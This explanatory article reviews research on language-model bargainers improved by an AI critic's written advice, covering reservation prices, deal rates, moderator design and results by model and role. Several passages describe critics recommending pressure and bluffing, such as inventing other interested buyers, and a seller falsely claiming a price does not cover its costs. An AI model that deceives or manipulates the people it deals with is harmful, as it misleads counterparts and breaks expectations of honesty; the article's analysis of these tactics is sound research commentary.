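# Improving language-model bargainers with feedback from an AI critic

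## Bargaining games and feedback between language models

In bargaining, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price. Both usually gain from a trade, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer wants a lower one, and each keeps its own limit private. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play either side in plain English. One model writes the seller's messages, another writes the buyer's, and they take turns until they agree on a price or one of them ends the negotiation.

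Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, added another model, the critic, to this arrangement. The critic reads the finished negotiation and writes suggestions for one side, the player, which then tries again with those suggestions in its prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The player's opponent is the rival. A moderator, also a language model, reads the dialogue and decides whether the two sides are still talking, have a deal or have broken off. One message is a turn, and one whole negotiation, from opening offer to deal or breakdown, is a round.

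### One sale in numbers

A reservation price is the worst price at which a side still prefers a deal to no deal. It depends on what that side would do if the talks failed, not on the price it hopes to get. A seller who bought a desk lamp for $10 and can return it to the wholesaler for the same amount has a reservation price of $10. A buyer who can get an identical lamp down the road for $20 has a reservation price of $20. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) use the same reasoning in *Used Car Salesbots?* for a bag of rice that the seller could sell on the open market for $1 and the buyer could buy there for $2.

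If a seller will accept no less than $10 and a buyer will pay no more than $20, any price between those limits leaves both better off. This range is called the zone of possible agreement. Each side's surplus is the difference between the price and its own limit, or reservation price. At $17 the seller gains $7 and the buyer $3; at $12 the seller gains $2 and the buyer $8. The total is $10 in both cases. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, accordingly describe bargaining as a mix of two games, a cooperative one over whether to close a deal and a competitive one over the price. The seller's share of the surplus is (p − c)/(v − c), where p is the price, c is the seller's cost and v is the buyer's limit. That share is 70% at $17 and 50% at the midpoint, $15.

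If the buyer's limit were $8, no price would suit both sides and the right outcome would be no deal. Neither side knows at the start whether a deal is possible, and models sometimes agree to deals they should refuse. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models, a third of which had no workable price. As a seller, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sold below its own reservation price in 2.3% of those cases, and in 11.5% of them when the buyer was o3, another OpenAI model. Deng and colleagues found that Google's Gemini sometimes treated its minimum price as a target until they added instructions that the minimum was absolute. In these experiments the reservation price is only an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow.

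An anchor is an early price that pulls later offers towards it. A seller who opens at $30 for the lamp hopes $17 will later look like a bargain. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measures an opening offer by its distance from the midpoint of the zone, which is $15 here. Bergemann and colleagues divide the seller's opening by the reservation price, which gives 3 here. By their measure, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. o3 also took the largest share of the surplus as a seller, 77%. But a high anchor is not the only way to get a good price, since Gemini 2.5 Pro took 73% from an ordinary opening and conceded more slowly than any other seller.

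### Why a better price can be a worse result

The deal rate is the share of rounds that end in a deal. Expected surplus is the average surplus over all rounds, with a failed round counted as zero. It therefore equals the deal rate multiplied by the average surplus per deal, and it can fall while prices rise. Here is the lamp seller before and after some advice, with invented figures:

| | Average price in deals | Surplus per deal | Deal rate | Expected surplus |
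|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | $15 | $5 | 95% | $4.75 |
| After advice, many deals lost | $17 | $7 | 60% | $4.20 |
| After advice, fewer deals lost | $17 | $7 | 80% | $5.60 |

The average price rises by $2 in both of the lower rows, but in one of them the seller would have done better to ignore the advice. Following the advice breaks even at a deal rate of about 68%, since 0.68 × $7 is roughly $4.75.

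That point depends heavily on the seller's cost. If the lamp had cost $14, the surplus per deal would rise from $1 to $3, and even at a deal rate of 60% the expected surplus would rise from $0.95 to $1.80. The prices and broken deals are the same as before, but the conclusion reverses. Calculating expected surplus from a price gain therefore requires knowing or assuming a reservation price. This matters when reading Fu and colleagues, who score players by the final deal price. Their game also uses $10 and $20, but as the buyer's and seller's scripted opening offers, not as reservation prices.

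A bargainer can win a larger share of the surplus in the deals it completes and still do worse overall if it completes fewer of them. Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on transcripts of a stronger model's negotiations, without using a critic, and then tested them as sellers against GPT-4.1. The larger model's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 39% to 58%, but its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%, so its expected share (the product of the two) fell from about 38% to 29%. The smaller model's share in completed deals rose from 33% to 61% while its deal rate fell only from 80% to 70%, so its expected share rose from about 26% to 43%.

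A bargainer with a low deal rate can still do well. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply chains, reports that GPT-4o-mini failed to close 15.4% of its deals but had a higher expected profit as a buyer than the much newer GPT-5.2 ($2,782 against $2,059), because GPT-5.2 agreed to terms that left more for the seller. A bargainer can also get good prices and close many deals. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate in each role. As a seller, it opened with a very high price and then lowered it fast enough to close.

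### Advice in the prompt, rewards in the weights

The critic's advice works through in-context learning, in which text in the prompt changes a model's behaviour while its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) stay the same. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) traces the first systematic demonstration to OpenAI's GPT-3. Given a few English words with their French translations, such a model can translate a new word. In the bargaining loop, the prompt contains earlier negotiations and the critic's comments on them. A comment to the lamp seller might read, "You dropped from $20 to $16 in one step, so next time come down a dollar at a time." If the negotiations and comments are removed from the prompt, the seller returns to its original behaviour.

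The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. The model plays many rounds, each round gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the messages from high-scoring rounds more likely. Bergemann and colleagues had their model play each sale eight times and compared every attempt with the average of the eight. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded theirs with its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback in words, divides the field mainly by whether the effect of feedback lasts. Feedback in a prompt redirects the current attempt, while the changes made by training on feedback persist and shape every later conversation.

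A numerical reward also leaves out the reasons behind it. Under the surplus part of the reward that Bergemann and colleagues used, a seller scores zero whether it refuses $8 for the $10 lamp or accepts. The training signal could not distinguish the correct refusal from the $2 loss, though a critic could have explained the mistake in a sentence. Because closing a deal sometimes earned a positive score on this part and walking away never did, training pushed the models towards closing, and they lost most of the improvement in terms that they had gained from earlier fine-tuning.

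The critic's feedback could also have failed to improve the player's bargaining. A surplus of $7 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the negotiation, whereas written advice is only as good as the model that writes it, and the player may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the source of the criticism shares the blind spots of the model it criticises. This is a concern here because Fu and colleagues used the same model as player and critic.

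Fu and colleagues worked through the prompt because reinforcement learning on large models was too expensive and many researchers had no access to the underlying models. Prompting can also be expensive, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who tried something similar in preliminary experiments, found it too expensive to run at scale. Fu and colleagues also hoped their conclusions would carry over to models whose weights are trained. They thought this fairly likely because other researchers had found a close relation between in-context learning and gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights.

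How much can that hope bear? Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, work out what the relation amounts to. Language models consist of stacked blocks, each with an attention layer, which mixes in information from the rest of the prompt, followed by an ordinary neural network. Write a for the attention layer's output without some piece of text in the prompt, a* for its output with that text, and W for the first weight matrix of the network that follows. Leaving the text in has exactly the same effect as taking it out and adding to W the matrix

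ΔW = W(a* − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Applying W + ΔW to a gives Wa*, which is what the network would have received with the text in place. In this sense a prompt does act like a change of weights. But the computer never calculates or stores ΔW, and because ΔW depends on a, it differs from one word of the conversation to the next. Dherin and colleagues derive true gradient descent on a recognisable task only for a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights, and their experiments use simple linear functions. They say the mechanisms of in-context learning are still largely unknown. Their results fall far short of showing that a seller with a critic's notes in its prompt will bargain like a seller trained on prices. Until someone trains the weights and compares the two, a gain from the critic can be credited only to the prompt.

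### From Go to haggling

The idea came from AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that its neural network knew nothing about the game and began by playing random moves against itself. The program used the results of those games to update the network's weights, then repeated the process with the improved network. After three days, without having studied any human games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

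Fu and colleagues wanted language models to improve each other by playing games in natural language. This might produce strong systems with very little human labelling, but they warned that it could also leave those systems with little human oversight. They first tried board games and text-based role-playing games, but the models of early 2023 had trouble following the rules. They then turned to bargaining, which has rules that fit in a paragraph and ends with a price that anyone can compare.

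The critic, which helps one player against the other, has no equivalent in AlphaGo Zero, where a player meets only an opponent. Fu and colleagues credit another influence for the critic, constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that trains models using feedback from a model. They kept the feedback as text instead of reducing it to a score.

The term "self-play" only loosely fits the main experiments of Fu and colleagues. It usually means that an agent improves by interacting with copies of itself or with counterparts that evolve alongside it, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) explains. In these experiments, only the player improves, using feedback from an AI critic. The rival is always GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and it starts every round with no memory of the last one.

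A fixed rival makes results easier to interpret, because a shift in the average price must come from the player's side or from chance. Training both sides can also lead to worse outcomes. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model in both roles against itself, prices shifted towards the seller, the pair closed fewer deals, and in some conditions the total surplus fell by as much as 14% of what was available. The drawback of a fixed rival is that the player may only have learned to exploit that rival's weaknesses.

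A more important difference for judging results is that two bargainers can both leave with nothing, whereas in Go one player's loss is the other's win. Three questions therefore need answers before anyone can say that a critic has helped. The first is which models improve, and whether they improve as buyer or as seller.

The lamp seller could reach $17 in three ways. It could use firmness, asking for more or conceding less without false claims or added pressure. It could use pressure, making the buyer feel they would lose something by refusing, for example by mentioning that another customer is on the way to the shop. Or it could bluff, swearing without any basis that the lamp cost $16. (Mentioning the other customer is also a bluff if the seller invented them.) All three would show up as the same $2 gain in price.

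The last question is how many deals the player loses in getting a better price, and whether the better price on the remaining deals makes up for those losses.

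## Setting up the players, the critic and the memory

Fu and colleagues had their models bargain over a balloon, and they report that the results hold for other items. Before the talks begin, each side receives written instructions with the rules and its aim. In the scripted openings, the seller says that this is a good balloon and its price is $20, and the buyer asks whether the seller would consider $10. The models then write their own messages, each reading the whole conversation so far before it answers, until the moderator finds a deal or a breakdown.

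The critic, which runs on the same model as the player, then reads all the player's negotiations so far and all the earlier advice, and writes three suggestions for getting a better price. The player starts the next round with the past negotiations, the earlier advice and the new suggestions in its prompt, while its GPT-3.5-turbo rival starts with its history cleared. A run is a series of rounds in which advice builds up, and each new run starts with an empty memory.

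```
for each run:
    memory = empty                          # belongs to the player
    for each round:
        dialogue = [seller asks $20, buyer offers $10]
        repeat:
            the next side writes a message
                the player reads: instructions + memory + dialogue
                the rival reads:  instructions + dialogue
            state = moderator(last four exchanges)
        until state is DEAL or NO DEAL
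        save the state, and the price if there is one
        advice = critic(memory + dialogue)  # three suggestions
        add to memory: dialogue, advice, promise to beat the last price
```

Fu and colleagues ran the loop at two lengths. To test whether a model could use advice, they played one round before the advice and one after it, and repeated this 500 times. To test whether it could keep improving, they played 200 runs of five rounds each. The models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt leads to a different negotiation each time and a single run is weak evidence. In May 2023, 500 rounds cost about $120 with GPT-4 and about $10 with GPT-3.5-turbo.

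The word "round" may confuse users of the code because it can mean a whole negotiation or one exchange within it. The sample command in the code repository, *GPT-Bargaining* (Fu, 2023), sets n_exp=200, n_rollout=5 and n_round=10. The first two settings match the 200 runs of five rounds, so n_round is presumably the limit on exchanges within one negotiation. In the paper, the moderator reads the last four "rounds", which also means exchanges.

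### From $16 to $17

In the paper's worked example, Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model, played both seller and critic. In the first round, the seller turned down $10 and $15 and named $18 as its lowest price. It then accepted $16, which the buyer had said was the most it could pay. The critic then made three suggestions, and the second round ended at $17.

| The critic's advice | What the seller did in the next round |
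|---|---|
| Stress the balloon's qualities and how rare it is | Described "high quality latex" and a "one-of-a-kind piece" by expert artisans |
| Build rapport, so the buyer feels that a trusted seller is offering a good deal | Offered $17 "because I trust you and value your business", today only |
| Be willing to walk away, and mention other interested buyers | Refused $15 and stayed at $17, without mentioning other buyers |

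Fu and colleagues draw the link in the top row themselves, and the link in the middle row is just as clear. The link in the bottom row is weaker. The seller did hold out, but the reason it gave, that $15 "does not even cover my costs", appears nowhere in the advice.

The seller's stated minimum fell from $18 to $17 between the two rounds, but the seller gave up the $18 as soon as the buyer made another offer and held to the $17. The buyer was no firmer, since it paid $17 one round after calling $16 its limit, and it had no memory of having said so. The advice clearly shaped the seller's wording, but it is much less clear whether the wording earned the extra dollar. Refusing a second concession could have been enough by itself, and the gain could also have been chance.

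### A target that rises with the price

After the critic's three suggestions, the player's prompt includes a reply in the seller's voice, in which the seller agrees to use the feedback and to sell at a higher price "(higher than $16.0) than the previous round". The odd format of the number suggests that a program wrote this sentence and filled in the price. The seller starts the second round with both the suggestions and a target price above $16.

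As long as prices improve, the price to beat rises every round. A seller that gets $17 must get more than that in the next round, with only $3 left between $17 and its opening offer of $20. Fu and colleagues note that each improvement makes the next one harder because it raises the baseline.

The target is also based on a single price, which may have been a lucky one. Suppose a seller usually gets $16 and then meets a buyer who pays $19. In the next round it will try to beat $19, so an ordinary buyer will have to pay nearly the full asking price or leave. The promise doesn't include closing the deal. Such a target could raise prices and break deals even if the critic's advice were worthless, so players with and without a critic can be compared only if both have the same number to beat.

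### How the moderator decides

The moderator is another copy of GPT-3.5-turbo, with labelled examples in its prompt. It reads the last four exchanges, which Fu and colleagues found to be enough, and labels the negotiation as still going, deal or no deal.

The moderator was better at spotting deals than breakdowns. To fix this, Fu and colleagues ran many negotiations, checked them for the moderator's mistakes, and added the misread ones to its prompt with the right labels. They repeated this until, by their own inspection, the moderator was right a little over 90% of the time. They tuned no other prompt by hand. The remaining errors can bias the deal rate as well as add noise to it.

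Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, reused two of the moderator's examples to judge sales of second-hand goods, and so did *Planning with Diffusion Models for Target-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2025), although both examples are recognisably about the balloon or its price. In one, the buyer suggests meeting at $15 and the seller agrees, which is a deal. In the other, the buyer asks for a lower price and the seller says it can sell for $15. This is not a deal, because the buyer hasn't accepted, though a careless reader could easily count it as one.

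Deng, Zhang and colleagues also made the judgement steadier by sampling the moderator's answer several times. They scored "deal" as 1 and "no deal" as −1 and required an average of 1, so a single "no deal" kept the negotiation open. But the moderator had only those two labels, so it could not recognise a breakdown. In one transcript, the buyer gives up on a mattress, and the two models then spend three more exchanges wishing each other a great day until they reach the limit of eight.

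The bargainers can also mark deals themselves. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the buyer accepts by writing a DEAL tag with a price that must match the seller's last offer exactly, so a program can check it without interpreting any prose. In *LLM Rationalis?*, every message has separate fields for the current offer and for whether the speaker thinks there is an acceptable deal. This second method needs a check that both sides agree. With current models, tags are probably the better choice, with a moderator as a backup for when a bargainer forgets to use them.

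### The same model as critic, or a different one

Using the same model as player and critic suits a test of whether models can improve on their own, because it rules out help from a stronger model. Someone who only wants better prices has no reason to use the same model for both.

Using the same model as player and critic also makes failures hard to interpret. If a weak model doesn't improve, it may have written poor advice or ignored good advice, and the average price is the same in both cases. Using one critic for all players separates these two explanations. The repository's sample command sets the player's model and the critic's model separately, so this takes one change.

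The best evidence on how much worse a weak critic performs comes from a system that coaches people. *ACE* (2024) describes a system that reads a student's negotiation and flags mistakes from a list drawn up with experienced negotiation teachers. It normally runs on GPT-4o. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it did worse overall, and especially at judging prices. Its F1 score was 0.65 for weak first offers and 0.48 for weak counteroffers. (F1 combines the share of flagged mistakes that are real with the share of real mistakes that get flagged, and 1 is perfect.) Accuracy stayed above 90% in both categories, but where mistakes are rare, a critic can reach that by approving nearly everything. These results measure how well the system spots errors, not how well it advises a model, but a critic that can't tell weak counteroffers from strong ones is unlikely to give good advice about them.

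A stronger critic should also be cheaper than a stronger player, because it writes once per round and the player writes at every turn.

The wording of the critic's task also matters. Deng, Zhang and colleagues took theirs directly from the repository. It casts the model as a coach in a bargaining game and asks for three short, one-sentence suggestions on how the buyer can get a lower price, but not for advice on how to avoid losing the sale. These instructions do little to prompt the critic to write "you were about to lose this buyer, so take the $16", even when that would be the most useful advice.

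### The whole history or a short list of tactics

By the start of the fifth round, the player's prompt contains four complete negotiations and twelve suggestions from the critic. Keeping everything should help because advice such as "build rapport" is vague, and a past dialogue shows how the player interpreted it and what the rival did next. The history also shows the critic which of its suggestions have already failed.

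But the player's mistakes stay in the prompt as well. A seller that gave in at $16 in the first round still sees that dialogue for the rest of the run, and language models tend to continue the patterns they are given. The prompt also grows faster than the number of rounds, since GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote longer messages after each round of advice. The practice rounds all concern one balloon, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues object that a new item needs a fresh series, which they consider impractical in real use. A short list of tactics might carry over to the next sale, because advice such as "come down a dollar at a time" also applies to other items.

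A list has its own weakness, because a model can follow all the advice on it and still ignore the person it is talking to. One of their transcripts shows this. The buyer wanted a mattress listed at $150 and had a target price of $135. The critic suggested offering cash, asking about flaws and asking about upcoming promotions. The buyer tried these in order in its first three messages, and the seller said no to each. It then offered $135, was turned down and gave up. Another buyer in the same sale, which made a new plan before each message, proposed $137.50 and closed at $138. This is one example chosen to show the strengths of a competing method, so it can't establish that lists do worse.

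*METRO* (2026) gets around this by moving the critic into the negotiation. Before the buyer's next message, the critic reads the conversation so far and makes three suggestions, which the buyer's instructions require it to use. This keeps the advice up to date, but it also changes the method, because the player gets help with the current sale and does not have to learn from an earlier one. A gain from live coaching is therefore not evidence that a player can improve between rounds, although *METRO* gives its method the same name as Fu and colleagues' method.

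For a used-car sale, *ACE* used a smaller version of the original memory, containing one earlier negotiation and the three suggestions that followed it. This is a sensible starting point, and adding older rounds one at a time would then show whether they help.

### A rival with or without memory

A buyer that forgets earlier rounds acts like a new customer each time. This suits a shop with few repeat customers, but it hides how some tactics can backfire when repeated. For example, the seller told the balloon buyer about a special price for valued customers, available only that day. A buyer who remembered this and heard the same offer the next day might well stop believing the seller.

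A rival with memory could also use the earlier price as an argument. For example, a buyer who paid $16 last time could cite that price when the seller says $17 is the minimum. In repeated dealings, such as those between a manufacturer and a supplier, a rival without memory makes the player's job too easy. But if the rival remembers, both sides change from round to round, and a flat price could mean that the player learned nothing or that both learned equally fast. It is easier to start with a rival without memory, then give it the transcripts of earlier rounds (but no critic) and see how much of the player's gain remains.

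### Stated or absent reservation prices

Fu and colleagues report no cost for the seller, no limit for the buyer and no value for a failed deal in the balloon game. A game without these figures is simple, and the models have no limits to break. But without a reported cost, readers can't tell whether $15 really failed to cover the seller's cost or when the seller should have walked away. Anyone replicating the study should check the repository's prompt folder, lib_prompt, for any such figures and publish the full prompts with the results.

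Stating a target price does not solve the problem. Deng, Zhang and colleagues described the mattress buyer as trying to buy at $135 but didn't say whether it could pay more, so a buyer could either stop at $135 or go higher without breaking its instructions. One buyer told the seller that $135 was the most it could offer, and lost the mattress. Another followed a second model's advice and accepted $145.

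*ACE* gives its used-car bargainers much clearer roles. The buyer has $13,500 from an insurance company and can get a Ford for that amount, but would rather have the seller's Honda. The seller has an offer of $12,500 from a dealer. Each side therefore knows its limit, the reason for it and what happens if the talks fail, and the zone of possible agreement is $1,000 wide. In a second scenario, about a summer sublet, the seller is also told that securing a deal matters more than getting the highest price. The reported details of the balloon game don't include how players should weigh the two.

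In other games, players know what they will get if they don't reach a deal. The human sellers in *GLEE* (2024) are told that their product is worth at least $8,000 to them and that they can stop at any time and sell it to someone else for $8,000. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), both sides are told that they get nothing if they run out of turns without a deal. Either rule gives a model a basis for comparing a poor price with no sale.

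GPT-4.1 sometimes sold below its own limit, and other models have ignored limits too. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) paired sellers who valued an object at 60 with buyers willing to pay only 40, and the buyers ended up paying more than 40. The code should therefore mark every deal that breaks a player's stated limit. Otherwise a critic could raise a seller's average price by finding buyers who ignore their budgets, and the increase would be mistaken for bargaining skill.

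### Scripted or free opening offers

Fu and colleagues scripted the openings because deal prices varied too widely in their early trials. The script makes rounds comparable, but it also pulls prices towards $15, the midpoint between the scripted prices of $20 and $10. In one set of 500 games, the average price before any advice was $14.74, $15.40 or $16.26, depending on which of three models was selling. A script of $30 and $10 would probably have raised those averages without any change in bargaining skill.

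The script also fixes the first offer, one of the things a critic could most easily improve. Two of the six kinds of mistake that *ACE* looks for concern the first offer, and its advice on them is specific. It told a student who planned to open at $12,500 for the Honda to try something closer to $10,530. A balloon seller can't use advice like that. When a critic recommended anchoring, a GPT-4 seller kept to $20 but described the balloon as "worth $25". Scripting the price may have pushed the seller away from firmness, in the sense of asking for more, and towards making claims about value.

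Letting models choose their own opening offers means that differences between them can affect the bargaining again. In *LLM Rationalis?*, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, consistently opened near the top of the seller's range whether its bargaining position was strong or weak. Two models may reach different final prices simply because they opened at different prices.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) offers a compromise in an optional setting that draws the buyer's first offer at random between 25% and 30% of the list price, which would be $5 to $6 for the balloon. The opening then varies a little but does not depend on the model. A script is still the easiest choice for a first experiment. If the critic helps there, a second experiment can let the models choose their own openings and record the first offer separately from the concessions that follow, to distinguish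 a seller who learned to bargain from one who learned only to start higher.

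## Which models improve, and whether as buyer or seller

In May 2023, Fu and colleagues tested six models in the balloon game: GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude-instant and Claude-v1.3 from Anthropic, Jurassic-2 from AI21, and Command from Cohere. All six could hold a casual conversation, but the game also required three progressively harder skills: following the rules of bargaining, getting a better price after one round of advice, and continuing to improve the price over several rounds.

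All six models are long obsolete, so their ranking is only of historical interest. The sizes of the gains are still worth knowing for comparison with later claims, and so are the weak points in the evidence.

Fu and colleagues ranked GPT-3.5-turbo, the fixed opponent, below GPT-4 and above Claude-instant. They considered GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3 roughly equal on general benchmarks, but the two did not bargain equally well.

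### Two models that dropped out early

Cohere's model did not distinguish prices that were good for it from prices that were bad. As a buyer, it offered $17 after the seller had agreed to its suggestion of $15. As a seller, it refused $10, then named $8 when the buyer asked for its lowest price. A person played the other side in both examples, so a confused opposing model can't explain these mistakes.

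AI21's model could play the game but did not act on the critic's advice. Its seller refused $10, asked for $12 and came down to $11 as soon as the buyer suggested it. The critic then told it to stress the balloon's unique qualities, create a sense of urgency and get the buyer to talk about their needs. In the next round the seller again asked for $12 and settled for $11. Claude-instant's critic gave its seller very similar suggestions, and that seller did act on them, so the problem in this example seems to be the player rather than the critic.

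Fu and colleagues excluded both models based on transcripts rather than average prices. They also gave every player the same instructions, apart from formatting, so a model may have failed partly because the wording didn't suit it. Still, it is sensible to read a handful of dialogues first, because if a seller takes $8 after refusing $10, its average price over 500 games doesn't show how well it follows advice.

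### One round of advice for a seller

Three of the remaining models played the seller before and after one round of advice, 500 times each. Fu and colleagues also tested human suggestions. They wrote ten themselves and, for each game, gave the seller three of these at random in place of the critic's three.

| Seller | Average price before advice | After the critic's suggestions | After three random human suggestions |
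|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $16.26 | $17.03 (+$0.77) | $16.83 (+$0.57) |
| Claude-instant | $14.74 | $15.98 (+$1.24) | $16.33 (+$1.59) |
| Claude-v1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 (+$1.58) | $16.89 (+$1.49) |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain gains of this size. Suppose individual prices have a standard deviation of $2, a plausible figure when nearly all of them fall between $10 and $20. If nothing had really changed, the averages of two sets of 500 prices would then differ by less than about 25 cents 95% of the time. The smallest gain in the table is more than twice that. (Broken deals have no price, so the real sets are somewhat smaller than 500 and the margin somewhat wider.)

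GPT-3.5-turbo gained the least, but it started highest, with only $3.74 between its average and the $20 asking price. With the critic's help, it closed 21% of that gap, while Claude-instant closed 24% of its gap and Claude-v1.3 closed 34%. On this measure, Claude-v1.3, the strongest of the three, benefited most from the advice, and the two weaker models benefited about equally.

A model that improves a lot is not necessarily a good seller. Even with the critic's advice, Claude-instant sold the balloon for less on average than GPT-3.5-turbo did without it, so switching to GPT-3.5-turbo would have raised the price more than adding the critic did. Claude-v1.3 started 86 cents behind GPT-3.5-turbo, despite its better benchmark results, and the advice did little more than close that gap.

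As sellers, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1.3 both ended close to $17, whether the advice came from the critic or from people. The similar prices may be due more to the buyer than to the sellers. If a GPT-3.5-turbo buyer seldom goes much above $17 when a seller pushes a little harder, two sellers of quite different skill will look equally good.

### Ten human suggestions did about as well

Averaged over the three models, the critic's suggestions raised the price by $1.20 and human suggestions raised it by $1.22. The critic's suggestions raised it by 20 cents more than the human ones for GPT-3.5-turbo and 9 cents more for Claude-v1.3, but 35 cents less for Claude-instant. Only the Claude-instant difference exceeds the 25-cent margin.

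This result casts some doubt on the idea behind the method. The critic had read the negotiation it was commenting on, while the human suggestions were chosen at random, so a seller that had given in too early might get a tip about something it already did well. If fitting the advice to the transcript mattered much, the critic's feedback should have helped clearly more than the random suggestions.

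The critics' advice suggests why it didn't. "Highlight how rare and special it is", "create a sense of urgency" and "be willing to walk away" could all have been written without seeing the dialogue. None of them names a price the seller offered or a concession it should have withheld. In another example, a critic running on GPT-4 seems to have repeated standard negotiation advice without considering the game it was shown. It told its buyer to use silence by waiting longer before replying. Silence can unsettle a person, but a language model reading text doesn't experience the wait. The GPT-4 buyer typed the word "pause" between asterisks and then bought the balloon for $13.

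Fu and colleagues draw a milder conclusion, that the critic's advice is comparable to human advice but more scalable. They wanted to know only whether the critic could do about as well as people. They say their comparison may underestimate human feedback, because a person who read each game might have given better advice. But they add that people couldn't reasonably write three new suggestions for each of the 1,500 games, whereas a critic can.

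The point about scale holds only for tailored human advice, which they didn't test. The human advice they did test was a list of ten tips, which takes a few minutes to write, gives 120 different sets of three, and can be reused without extra work, while a critic has to process the dialogue and generate feedback after every round. Anyone who wants to show that a critic is worth the extra computation should test whether it outperforms a fixed list like this one.

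This result doesn't show that fitted advice is useless, partly because both conditions may have helped the seller in ways other than advice. In both, the seller was playing for a second time, and if the rest of its prompt was the same, it could also see its first game and a price to beat. If those things produced most of the gain, both kinds of advice would look equally good because neither did much.

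The comparison also covers only a single step, with sellers only and without GPT-4. Generic tips should work best at the start, when the seller has tried nothing yet. By the fourth round, the seller has already praised the balloon's latex and thanked the buyer for being a valued customer, and a critic that could see which of those moves had failed might do better than a fixed list of tips. A stronger critic might also write advice that depends more on the transcript. The balloon results don't rule out either possibility.

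### Buyers gained less than sellers

Fu and colleagues compared the two roles, again over 500 games. The two weaker models, Claude-instant and GPT-3.5-turbo, raised the price by $1.0 and $1.7 as sellers but lowered it by only $0.2 and $0.5 as buyers. The two stronger models, Claude-v1.3 and GPT-4, lowered it by $1.2 and $3.0 as buyers.

The caption with these numbers lists the models and the gains separately. If both lists are in the same order, the results are as follows, with the seller gains from the earlier table included. A dash means neither the table nor the caption gives a figure.

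| Model | Gain as seller, from the table | Gain as seller, from the figure | Gain as buyer, from the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant | $1.24 | $1.0 | $0.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $0.77 | $1.7 | $0.5 |
| Claude-v1.3 | $1.58 | – | $1.2 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | $3.0 |

For buyers, this order fits the other results, since Claude-instant also fails to improve as a buyer over five rounds and GPT-4 gets the best prices. For sellers, the table and figure conflict. GPT-3.5-turbo gains 77 cents in the table and more than twice that in the figure, too large a difference to be due to chance with 500 games each. Swapping the two models in the figure would restore the table's ranking, but both gains would then be larger than in the table, one by 23 cents and the other by 46.

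Fu and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, though they warn that the companies were constantly updating these models. The two sets of numbers may come from separate batches of games. The table is the safer source for sellers because it names the model beside each number. With either set of numbers, the weaker models gained more as sellers than as buyers.

GPT-3.5-turbo's 50-cent change as a buyer is probably not due to chance, but Claude-instant's 20-cent change is within the range of chance. Fu and colleagues describe both of these weak models as not improving in this role, but a small real gain for GPT-3.5-turbo would fit better with their later finding that it keeps improving as a buyer over several rounds.

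They treat the two stronger models as exceptions to the rule that buying is harder, since both could still improve as buyers. But Claude-v1.3 gained less as a buyer ($1.2) than as a seller ($1.58), so all three models with figures for both roles gained more when selling. GPT-4 may be an exception, but there is no one-step figure for it as a seller to compare with its $3.0 gain as a buyer.

The clearest comparison between buyer and seller comes from GPT-3.5-turbo playing against itself, because the game before any advice is the same whichever side later gets a critic. The average price in that game was $16.26, so the buyer had $6.26 of room to improve before reaching its opening offer of $10, and the seller had $3.74 before reaching $20. The buyer gained about 8% of its room, while the seller gained 21% on the lower of the two estimates.

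Buyers may have improved less because of the rival they faced, not because models learn that role less well. The scripted openings are the same distance from $15, yet two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo settled $1.26 above it, so the copy playing the buyer gave more ground. GPT-3.5-turbo therefore seems to have been a soft buyer and a fairly stubborn seller. Since it was always the rival, players trying to sell faced the soft buyer and players trying to buy faced the stubborn seller. Only tests with a different rival could show whether buyers are harder to improve or this rival is harder to push down than up.

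*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (2024) tested models on real products and prices from Amazon and also found buying much harder than selling. Larger models were not much better buyers than smaller ones. This seems to conflict with GPT-4's $3.0 gain, but the gain came from advice, and the 2024 paper tested how well models buy unaided. A large model could be a poor buyer on its own and still be good at following tips.

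*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* suggests that language-model buyers word their offers well enough but choose them poorly. When a simple program with fixed rules chose each of the buyer's offers and the model only put them into words, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, and profits rose about tenfold. If a critic tells such a buyer to show surprise or build rapport, its feedback addresses the wording and not the choice of offers.

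A seller can benefit more than a buyer from advice about wording, because it has a product to describe, and a phrase like "one-of-a-kind piece" gives the buyer a reason to pay more. A buyer has much less to say about a balloon it wants to get cheaply. Fu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the modest gains of their weaker buyers.

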